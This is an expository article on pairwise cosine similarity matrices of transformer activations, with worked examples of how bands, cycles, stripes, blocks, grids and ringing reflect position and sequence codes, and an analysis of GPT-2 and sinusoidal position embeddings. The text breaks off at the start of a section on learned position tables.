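# Pairwise similarity matrices of transformer activations: what they show about position and sequence

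## What the matrix is and how it is computed

A pairwise similarity matrix is a square table that scores the similarity of every pair of items in an ordered list. To study transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, researchers use it to compare the internal vectors that a model computes while it processes a text. A heatmap of the table often has stripes, blocks or grids. These patterns give a first hint of how the model represents word order, a running count, or a cycle like the months of the year. The method needs no training and only a few lines of code, but several choices made before plotting can change how the heatmap looks.

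### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of d numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each module adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any layer equals the initial vector plus everything the modules have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this decomposition as central to the field. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation. A text of T tokens therefore has T hidden states at every layer.

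### The recipe

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries, adding up the products to get the inner product, and dividing by both lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) defines the "self-cosine-similarity matrix" as the matrix whose cell in row i and column j holds the cosine similarity of the i-th and j-th token vectors.

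A single matrix product computes all the similarities. We stack the T hidden states of one layer as the rows of a table with d columns, then divide each row by its length to get U. The similarity matrix is S = UUᵀ, or U times its transpose, and a plotting program turns its T-by-T numbers into colours. For example, if three tokens have hidden states (3, 4), (8, 6) and (-4, 3), the lengths are 5, 10 and 5. The similarity is then 0.96 between the first and second tokens, 0 between the first and third, and -0.28 between the second and third, while each diagonal entry is 1.

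| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.96 | 1 | -0.28 |
| Token 3 | 0 | -0.28 | 1 |

The matrix S is symmetric, because the angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order. Its diagonal holds ones, because each vector is parallel to itself. It has no negative eigenvalues, because for any set of weights a, the quantity aᵀSa equals the squared length of the weighted sum of the unit vectors, which cannot be negative. This limits which values the cells can take together. If token A has similarity 0.9 with B, and B has 0.9 with C, then A and C must have similarity of at least 0.62, so part of the smoothness in a heatmap follows from geometry alone. The rank of S (the number of independent directions among its rows) is at most d. The three tokens above live in two dimensions, so their three-by-three matrix has rank 2. For real models,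 this limit matters only when the list contains more than d vectors.

### Other heatmaps that look alike

Of the square heatmaps common in papers on transformers, the attention map is the one most likely to be confused with a similarity matrix. An attention map belongs to a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on a query vector for i and a key vector for j. The model produces these vectors with two different learned matrices, so the weight from i to j need not equal the weight from j to i. Each row of weights sums to one. In most language models, a mask also sets every weight to the right of the diagonal to zero, because a head has access only to the current and preceding positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this restriction in its formal account of the residual stream.

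A similarity matrix has no learned parameters and no mask, so it compares token 3 with token 10 even though token 3 had no access to token 10. An attention map shows where one head moves information, whereas the similarity matrix shows how similar the hidden states are after all the heads and feed-forward networks below have acted. Two tokens can have nearly parallel hidden states although neither attends to the other, for instance because both drew on the same earlier token. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, makes the same distinction for a close relative of the matrix and adds that a symmetric measure of association does not establish the direction of causation.

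A covariance matrix is usually d-by-d. It compares features with each other (coordinate 5 of the hidden state with coordinate 80, say) and sums over all tokens. Shuffling the tokens leaves it unchanged, so it cannot show anything about sequence. Eliasof's "token covariance maps", despite their name, are T-by-T tables of centred inner products between tokens, so they belong with similarity matrices.

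Layer-by-layer heatmaps have one row per layer. *OrthoRank* (2025) contains two, for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, in which each cell compares a token at one layer with the same token at another. Both have a bright band along the diagonal because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, which is a large running sum, so neighbouring layers look alike. An identical band in a token-by-token matrix would need a different explanation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common way to compare layers, starts from the token-by-token matrices that this report covers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas, which take the table of centred inner products between tokens at each of two layers and reduce the pair to a single number, losing all detail about individual tokens.

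### Choices that change the picture

The first choice is which layer to use. Eliasof followed one multiple-choice question through Pythia-410M, a small open model. In the early layers, the association between tokens was spread broadly over the prompt. In the middle layers, a few patterns dominated the whole map, and in the late layers, blocks appeared that lined up with the question and the answer options. Eliasof measured this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. A low value means that a few directions account for nearly all of the total. Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, the effective rank reached its minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose again. Heatmaps from different layers can therefore look quite different, and an author who shows only one should explain why they chose that layer.

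In a single text, each hidden state mixes what the model encodes about the position with what it encodes about the word there. With many texts, one can either average their similarity matrices or average the hidden states at each position and then compute one matrix from these positional averages. Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a position part and a word part, both of length 1, that the word parts are all at right angles to each other and to the position parts, and that the position parts of two neighbouring tokens have similarity 0.8. In one text, the two tokens then have similarity 0.4, because the word parts double the squared lengths without adding to the inner product. Averaging the matrices of 100 texts still gives 0.4. Averaging the hidden states over the 100 texts first gives 0.79, because the word parts largely cancel. Real hidden states don't separate this neatly,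 but the two methods still differ in this way wherever word content varies from text to text.

The results also depend on whether the compared tokens come from the same text or from different texts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) finds that the average cosine between the last-token hidden states of different prompts is roughly constant from layer to layer. Viswanathan and colleagues had earlier found that similarity rises through the layers of Llama, but they compared tokens within the same prompt. The later paper points out that a rise is expected in that case, because tokens in one prompt are updated together and draw on the same context.

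The analyst chooses the order of the rows. Token position is the obvious choice for text, but the rows can also be the values of a variable, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) compares seven prompts under three versions of a model in a 21-by-21 heatmap. Its rows are grouped by version, so comparisons within a version form three squares along the diagonal. Grouping the same rows by prompt would produce seven smaller squares instead. Reordering moves the cells without changing any value or eigenvalue, so any visible pattern depends on the order. Some analyses don't rely on visual inspection. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), the rows are words, and the measure is the correlation between the upper triangles of the hidden-state matrix and a reference matrix, a method neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis.

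A heatmap's colour scale can hide or exaggerate patterns in the matrix. The average cosine between prompts in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* was about 0.2 for the Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 for Pythia. On a fixed scale from -1 to 1, a Pythia heatmap with a regular pattern between 0.75 and 0.85 could look almost uniform. A scale fitted to the data would reveal that pattern, but it would also make trivial variation look large. The diagonal, where every value is 1, also takes up part of the range. Darker cells mean higher similarity in the heatmaps of Zuo and colleagues, whereas many other papers use brighter cells for higher similarity.

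### Centring

A high baseline such as Pythia's usually means that all the hidden states share a large common component, often because of a few outlier dimensions. Centring removes this component by subtracting the mean vector from every hidden state before scaling each one to length one. For example, suppose every vector in a set is the sum of a shared component of length 3 and its own component of length 1, which is at right angles to the shared component and to every other vector's own component. Any two of these vectors have inner product 3 × 3 = 9, and each has squared length 9 + 1 = 10, so their similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. Subtracting the shared component leaves only their own components, which have similarity 0.

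That calculation assumes that the analyst knows the shared component exactly. In practice the analyst subtracts the sample mean, which contains the shared component plus 1/n of each of the n vectors' private parts. After the subtraction, two different vectors have inner product -1/n and each has squared length 1 - 1/n, so their similarity is -1/(n-1) instead of 0. This is about -0.05 for 22 tokens, which is hardly visible, but -0.09 for the twelve months and -1 for two vectors. Negative similarities also appear when the private parts are not at right angles. Centred vectors always add up to zero, so some of their inner products must be negative, and if they all have the same length, the off-diagonal cells average exactly -1/(n-1). Pale negative regions in a centred heatmap are therefore not evidence that a model represents two things as opposites. A negative stripe deserves attention when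 its values are well below -1/(n-1).

Brain researchers encountered this problem first. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated brain responses to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. They gave the faces a reliable response pattern of their own (correlation 0.7 between the halves) and set all other correlations to 0.3. Subtracting the mean pattern in each half removed this difference, so that between the halves houses correlated with houses exactly as strongly as faces with faces. Within each half, faces and houses became perfectly anti-correlated, as any two conditions must after this subtraction. Garrido and colleagues advise working with the original data where possible, except when all the conditions covary very strongly. Hidden states with a baseline of 0.8 look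 like such a case, and lists of tokens are usually far longer than two, so centring is on balance the better default for transformers. Using a mean from a separate, larger body of text would avoid most of the artefact.

### What the matrix discards, and its relation to PCA

Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the vectors, so the matrix contains no information about them. In the three-token example above, replacing (8, 6) with (4, 3) or (800, 600) leaves every cell unchanged. If a model stores a quantity in the length of its vectors, a matrix of cosines will not show it. Plotting plain inner products instead gives the Gram matrix, which keeps the lengths, but long vectors then dominate the picture. Neither option is always better. When Eliasof used summaries of several such matrices to make predictions about models left out of the fit, centred cosines transferred best between families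 of tasks, but the rank of the raw hidden states gave the best fit to the models' capability.

The matrix also discards absolute orientation. Rotating all the hidden states together in their d-dimensional space leaves every angle unchanged, so the heatmap does not show which coordinates or directions carry a pattern. This matters for explaining the network's mechanism, because its later parts respond to particular directions. Nothing else is lost, since a Gram matrix determines its vectors up to a common rotation or reflection.

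The centred Gram matrix contains the same geometry as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for projecting vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. Let X be the table of centred hidden states, with T rows and d columns. PCA finds the eigenvectors of the d-by-d covariance matrix XᵀX/T, whereas the Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ. Suppose u is a unit eigenvector of K with a positive eigenvalue ω, so that XXᵀu = ωu. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives (XᵀX)(Xᵀu) = ω(Xᵀu). So Xᵀu is a principal direction, and the variance along it is ω/T. The coordinate of token i on that direction is √ω times the i-th entry of u. *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) uses the same derivation to prove that PCA and classical multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs a map from a table of distances, give the same result.

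A PCA scatter plot shows the two or three leading eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix, while the heatmap shows all of them at once. A curve that needs six dimensions loses half of them in a three-dimensional plot but none in the heatmap. The equivalence is exact only for inner products. Scaling the centred vectors to length one changes the eigenvalues by an amount that depends on how unequal the lengths were. A saved Gram matrix can be centred later by subtracting the mean of each row and of each column and adding back the overall mean. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) analyses this operation, which it calls double centring. A saved matrix of uncentred cosines cannot be centred this way because it no longer contains the vectors' lengths, so the analyst has to go back to the hidden states.

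### Earlier uses in other sciences

Biologists used pairwise similarity matrices half a century before anyone applied them to transformers. Gibbs and McIntyre introduced the dot plot in 1970. One protein or DNA sequence runs along each axis, a cell is black where the two residues match, and a stretch that both sequences share appears as a diagonal line. The dot plot is still the main tool for a first look at sequence similarity, according to *PatchWorkPlot*, a 2025 paper that presents software for drawing many dot plots together. Several other fields developed the same matrix independently as computers spread in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and *Historical Review of Recurrence Plots* (2017) lists the names it was given, including "contact map" and "distance matrix".

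In physics the matrix became the recurrence plot, which Eckmann, Kamphorst and Ruelle introduced in 1987 for systems that change over time. Each cell compares the system's states at two moments and is black if they lie within a chosen distance of each other. *Cross Recurrence Plot Based Synchronization of Time Series* explains that a periodic process produces long, evenly spaced parallel diagonals, and a mostly random one produces scattered dots.

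The similarity matrix closest to the one used for transformers comes from music. Foote published it in 1999, and in 2002 Cooper and Foote used it in *Automatic Music Summarization via Similarity Analysis* to pick representative excerpts from recordings. They cut a recording into ten frames per second, described each frame's sound spectrum with a short vector, and computed the cosine between every pair of vectors. A uniform passage appears as a bright square on the diagonal, and repeated material appears as stripes or rectangles away from it, at a distance equal to the time between the repetitions. They chose the cosine because it ignores loudness, so the loud opening theme of Vivaldi's *Spring* and its quiet repeat eight seconds later look alike in the matrix. In 2020, Wang and Chen applied the same kind of heatmap to transformers to compare the vectors that different models use to mark a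 token's position.

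## How bands, stripes, blocks and grids map onto structure

A heatmap shows the angles between vectors, and the reader has to infer an arrangement that would produce them. This is easier after working out the matrices for a few known arrangements. The lists below have at most twelve items, so a reader can check every number by hand.

### Bands that depend only on distance

Suppose a model marks position i by setting coordinates i, i + 1 and i + 2 to one and the rest to zero. Neighbouring positions share two of their three active coordinates, so their similarity is 2/3. Positions two steps apart share one, and positions further apart share none.

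| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each diagonal of the table holds a single value, so an entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers. This makes the table a Toeplitz matrix. A step of a given size turns the vector by the same angle wherever the step begins, as one would expect of a single ordered quantity with no special values. Brains contain many codes of roughly this kind. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, list regions where all cells have approximately the same response curve, each shifted to a different preferred value. The three active coordinates above are a crude version of that arrangement.

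Many heatmaps have a band that is brightest beside the diagonal and fades with distance, but is not exactly Toeplitz. This pattern is weaker evidence of a position code than an exact Toeplitz one, because the topic of a text can drift as easily as a position code. *Cross Recurrence Plot Based Synchronization of Time Series* attributes fading towards the corners of recurrence plots to drift. The band may also widen from one corner to the other if the code becomes coarser for larger values. A simple check is to average each diagonal and subtract the averages from the matrix. If nothing systematic remains, distance alone accounts for the pattern.

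### Wrap-round and cycles

If six points are evenly spaced on a circle, with point i at (cos(60°i), sin(60°i)), the similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle between them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1 | -0.5 |
| 3 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1 |
| 4 | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
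| 5 | -0.5 | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix is still Toeplitz, but the top-right and bottom-left corners are bright again because point 6 is a neighbour of point 1. A Toeplitz matrix that wraps round in this way is called circulant. Moving the first few items to the end of the list leaves its heatmap unchanged, which makes it easy to test for. A list of months from April to March should give the same heatmap as one from January to December. With an open-ended quantity, such as the years of a century, the same move splits the band in two.

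The eigenvectors of every symmetric circulant matrix are sines and cosines. To see why, let c(m) be the similarity of items m steps apart in a cycle of n items, and let v be the vector with entries cos(ωj), where ω = 2πk/n for some whole number k. The i-th entry of Sv is the sum over j of c(i - j) cos(ωj). Writing m for i - j turns this into a sum over m of c(m) cos(ωi - ωm). The limits of the sum don't matter, because everything repeats after n steps, and this is the only place where the argument uses the wrap-round. The addition formula for cosines then gives

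(Sv)ᵢ = cos(ωi) · Σ c(m) cos(ωm) + sin(ωi) · Σ c(m) sin(ωm).

Similarity is the same in both directions, so c(m) = c(-m), and the terms of the last sum cancel in pairs. This leaves v multiplied by λ = Σ c(m) cos(ωm), so v is an eigenvector. The same steps with sin(ωj) give a second eigenvector with the same λ. For the six points, λ is 3 for the cosine and sine that complete one period around the circle and 0 for every other frequency, so all six points lie in one plane.

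For a cycle, principal components come in cosine-sine pairs of equal variance, and a scatter plot of the leading pair is a closed loop when that pair completes one period. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) present a theory that derives such matrices from word statistics, and solve the case of an open-ended list whose matrix entries fall off exponentially with distance. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of periods, no two have the same variance, and the plot is an open curve.

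### Stripes every p steps

A model might encode only the remainder when the position is divided by p, for instance to keep track of a repeating format. With p = 3 and three mutually perpendicular vectors, six positions give:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
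| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The distance from the main diagonal to the nearest bright stripe equals the period. Placing the three vectors 120° apart on a circle would change the zeros to -0.5 without moving the stripes. If the hidden states also contain a slowly changing component, the stripes grow dimmer with distance from the diagonal.

A code with period p produces stripes at every multiple of p, and they run the full length of the matrix. A sentence that a text quotes twice can leave a single short stripe, as a repeated theme in music can. According to Marwan and Kurths, in *Line Structures in Recurrence Plots*, the length of the stripe gives the duration of the match, and a stripe at right angles to the diagonal marks a stretch that recurs in reverse order.

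A process that isn't periodic can still fill a plot with stripes. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, varied one parameter of the Rössler system, a set of three equations that is periodic at some settings and chaotic at others. The share of recurrence points on diagonal lines stayed near 0.94 across the settings, because smooth motion produces such lines whether or not it repeats exactly. Equal spacing between the stripes is therefore better evidence of periodicity than their number.

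### Blocks and checkerboards

*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), a study that includes gaze patterns, uses an artificial sequence to show the difference between stripes and blocks. For 200 steps the sequence cycles through seven categories, which produces diagonal stripes in the plot. For the next 200 it stays in each category for a long time, which produces solid squares.

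A solid square on the diagonal means a run of consecutive items has similar vectors. In a text, the run could be a segment such as a question or a list of answer options. If the analyst has sorted the rows by category, the run is a category instead. A bright rectangle away from the diagonal means two separate runs are of the same kind. An item unlike all the others appears as a dark cross, because its whole row and column are dark.

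When members of two categories alternate, the squares break up into a checkerboard. In this example two items have similarity 0.8 if they belong to the same category and 0.1 otherwise:

| | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

Sorting the rows and columns by category turns it into blocks:

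| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The stripes of the period-three matrix also turn into blocks if the positions are sorted by their remainder after division by three. Positions 1 and 4 then form one block, 2 and 5 another, and 3 and 6 the last. Stripes, checkerboards and blocks can therefore come from the same vectors in different orders. When similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue per category, equal to the number of vectors in that category, regardless of their order.

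When two categories strictly alternate, their checkerboard is identical to diagonal stripes spaced two steps apart. No calculation on that matrix can distinguish a code for the categories from one for odd and even positions, so the analyst needs a text in which the categories don't alternate. Oscillation without categories can also look similar. *Nonlinear methods to quantify Movement Variability in Human-Humanoid Interaction Activities* (2018) lists checkerboards and diagonal lines among the marks of an oscillating system such as a sine wave.

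A single graded quantity can produce two blocks in a heatmap, even when there are no separate categories. Suppose a model stores the numbers 1 to 4 as 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the same vector. All four point the same way, so every uncentred cosine similarity is 1. Centring changes the multipliers to -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The similarity is now 1 between numbers on the same side of the mean and -1 between numbers on opposite sides, so the heatmap shows two perfect blocks.

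### A two-dimensional grid read row by row

Some lists are really two-dimensional. The cells of a table reach a language model one after another, row by row. Take a 3-by-3 grid and let each cell's vector be the sum of a row part and a column part. The parts all have the same length, and different parts are at right angles. Two cells then have similarity 0.5 if they share a row or a column and 0 if they share neither. Numbering the cells 1 to 9 along the rows gives this matrix:

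| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
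| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix consists of nine 3×3 tiles. The three tiles on the main diagonal are filled squares, because they compare cells in the same grid row. Each of the other six contains a short diagonal line, because cells in different rows match only when they share a column. These lines form stripes three and six steps from the main diagonal. The matrix is the average of a block matrix for the rows and a period-three matrix for the columns. The spacing of the stripes gives the width of the grid, and the number of filled squares gives its height.

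Stripes every three steps would also appear if the model encoded only a period of three. The entries beside the diagonal distinguish this case from a grid. In the grid, cells 2 and 3 have similarity 0.5, but cells 3 and 4 have similarity 0 because a row ends between them. With a plain period, every pair of neighbours has the same similarity, even if the matrix also has a band around the diagonal. Subtracting the average of each diagonal therefore removes a plain period completely but leaves a regular trace of a grid's row ends. In a 30-by-30 grid, only about one neighbouring pair in thirty straddles a row end, so the breaks are easy to overlook in a small figure.

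Another test is to re-sort the matrix by reading the grid column by column. This swaps the squares and the stripes but leaves the matrix as a whole unchanged. The same re-sorting turns a plain period into three solid blocks with nothing outside them.

Real grids are rarely this clean. If the row part makes up a share w of each vector's squared length and the column part makes up the rest, cells in the same row have similarity w and cells in the same column have similarity 1 - w, so the squares are brighter than the stripes when the row part is larger. If neighbouring rows also have similar row parts, the tiles next to the main diagonal are brighter than those in the corners. An analyst who suspects a grid can plot the two parts separately. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this for tables of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model.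 They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a quantity from hidden states) for the row and column numbers, and plotted the similarities between the probes' weight vectors. Both heatmaps had a bright diagonal band with weaker stripes on either side.

### Ringing

Those weaker stripes are called ringing, after the ripples that signal engineers see around a sharp peak. As distance grows, similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Twelve points on a circle are enough to reproduce this pattern. If the point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the code contains the first two frequencies with equal weight, and two points separated by an angle δ have similarity (cos δ + cos 2δ)/2. The table compares this code with three others, in steps of 30°.

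| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency only | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | -0.87 | -1 |
| First two frequencies | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.18 | 0 |
| First two and a constant | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| All frequencies, no constant | 1 | -0.09 | -0.09 | -0.09 | -0.09 | -0.09 | -0.09 |

All the cosines equal 1 at distance zero, which produces the bright diagonal. A narrow band needs many frequencies so that the cosines cancel at every other distance. When all the frequencies are present, the cosines cancel completely except for the -1/(n-1) that centring always leaves. Two frequencies alone reinforce each other at some distances and cancel at others, which produces a trough at three and four steps and a rise towards six. Centring cannot account for the trough, because -0.5 is far below the -0.09 that centring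 leaves.

Gurnee and colleagues built a larger version from points on a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, so the ideal heatmap was a clean band. They then kept only the top five eigenvectors, which give the best five-dimensional approximation, and stripes appeared beside the band. Because the matrix is circulant, discarding eigenvectors means discarding frequencies, and for a single narrow peak the five that remain are the constant and the first two cosine-sine pairs. The stripes don't require exact sines and cosines, however. In their simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others, and the heatmap settled into a band with two rings.

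We should therefore expect ringing when a model packs many distinguishable values into few dimensions. A broad central band points to a few low frequencies. For bell-shaped response curves on a circle, De and Chaudhuri show that the number of dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of the variance is inversely proportional to the width of the curve.

The absence of side stripes is weaker evidence. With two frequencies, the stripes disappear once the lower frequency has at least four times the weight of the higher one, because similarity then keeps falling all the way to the opposite side of the circle. The higher frequency would still show up in the eigenvalues.

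### Ridges between two lists

A cross-similarity matrix compares one ordered list with another. It need not be symmetric, and the diagonal has no special status. If the two lists share a code, the best matches form a bright ridge. Suppose item j of list B has ones in coordinates j and j + 1, and item i of list A has the same vector as item 2i + 1 of list B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | B7 |
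|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The ridge advances two columns per row, so one step in A corresponds to two steps in B. If extended up to row 0, the ridge would meet it at column 1, so the offset is 1. If the rows were token positions and the columns character counts, the slope would be the average number of characters per token, about 4.5 according to Gurnee and colleagues. If the slope is one and the offset is nonzero, the lists advance at the same rate, but one stays a fixed number of steps ahead of the other.

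Marwan and Kurths prove that the ridge's slope at any point depends only on the relative speed of the two sequences there, whatever path they follow. When the relative speed varies, the ridge bends. They used the bent ridge to match depths between two sediment cores from the Lago di Mezzano in Italy, about 5 and 3.5 metres long, in which sediment had accumulated at different rates. This matching assumes that both sequences pass through the same states. *Cross Recurrence Plot Based Synchronization of Time Series* acknowledges that the method generally cannot distinguish a change of time scale from a difference in the underlying process.

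A ridge's offset from the diagonal can show what an attention head compares. Gurnee and colleagues passed vectors for the number of characters so far in a line, and vectors for the line's total width, through the query and key matrices of three heads. In one head the ridge lay on the diagonal, so equal numbers matched best. In the other two it was shifted in opposite directions. If a code repeats every p steps, the matrix can show several equally bright parallel ridges, and the offset is then known only up to a multiple of p.

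### Different codes, the same picture

All these readings work back from a picture to a code, but different codes can produce the same picture. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) reviews this problem for brain cells. The responses of individual cells determine all the distances between response patterns, but many different sets of cells produce the same distances. In the example of six points on a circle, two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, gave the six-by-six matrix above. Six detectors, one per point, give exactly the same matrix if each responds most strongly to its own point and less to the others, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. An engineer who wanted to change the network would need to know which of the two codes it uses.

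The matrix's eigenvalues can resolve other ambiguities in a heatmap. *Ramp-shaped neural tuning supports graded population-level representation of the object-to-scene continuum* reports a smooth pattern along the diagonal for responses in the human visual cortex to pictures ranging from single objects to whole scenes. This pattern could come from cells whose response rises steadily along the range or from cells that each prefer a narrow part of it. In simulations, steadily rising responses traced a straight line, whereas narrow preferences needed a space of much higher dimension. The eigenvalues can reveal this difference in dimension.

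The most troublesome case for position in text is a band that appears when the hidden states contain no position code. Suppose an attention head averages the vectors of the last three tokens, and the vectors of different tokens are at right angles. Neighbouring averages share two tokens, and averages two steps apart share one. Away from the start of the text, the similarities are therefore 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, identical to those of the position code that opened this section. Marwan demonstrates the same effect on pure noise. After he cut a random series into overlapping windows of six values, the recurrence plot contained diagonal lines up to 17 points long. The similarity matrix of a single text cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a cross-similarity matrix between two unrelated texts can. A band produced by a position code remains, because position 10, for example, has the same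 code in both texts, but a band produced by averaging disappears because the averages have no tokens in common.

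## GPT-2's learned position embeddings: a band with side stripes

GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stores a table of 1,024 vectors, one for each position it can handle, and adds the vector for position i to the vector of the token at that position. These position embeddings are parameters, so an analyst can examine them without running any text through the model. They contain no word content and have not passed through attention, so a band in their similarity matrix cannot come from attention heads averaging over overlapping sets of tokens.

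The model needs such a table because attention scores depend only on the token vectors and ignore their order, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains. The design does not specify that position 5 is next to position 6. The 1,024 vectors start as random numbers, and swapping two of them before training would make no difference, so any similarity between the vectors of neighbouring positions after training is a result of training.

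### The fixed encoding of the original transformer

The original transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, used a formula instead of a trained table. It splits the d coordinates of each position vector into d/2 pairs. Pair k of position i holds sin(ωₖi) and cos(ωₖi), where ωₖ = 10000^(-2k/d) and k runs from 0 to d/2 - 1. The inner product of positions i and j is then

Σ [sin(ωₖi) sin(ωₖj) + cos(ωₖi) cos(ωₖj)] = Σ cos(ωₖ(i - j)),

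by the subtraction formula for cosines. Only the difference i - j appears on the right. Setting i = j gives d/2 for every position, so all the vectors have the same length, and their cosine similarity is the plain average of the d/2 cosines. The similarity matrix is therefore exactly Toeplitz.

Adding more frequencies makes side stripes fade, as with the points on a circle in the previous section. The table gives the similarity for a version with four coordinates and for one with 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

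| Distance | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 coordinates (2 frequencies) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 768 coordinates (384 frequencies) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

With two frequencies, positions six steps apart look almost identical because the faster wave repeats every 6.28 positions. When there are 384 frequencies, the waves cancel for positions far apart, leaving a broad band with only faint ripples.

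Moving m positions along rotates each pair by the angle ωₖm, regardless of the starting position. *CAPE* (2021) writes this as a single matrix that maps the vector of any position n to that of position n + m. An attention head could in principle use such a matrix to attend a fixed number of tokens back. The similarity matrix doesn't distinguish forward from backward, because cos(ωₖm) is the same for m and -m, so position 5 is exactly as similar to 4 as to 6. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) reports that Vaswani and colleagues also tried a learned table and found that it performed about as well as the formula.

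### Heatmaps of three learned tables

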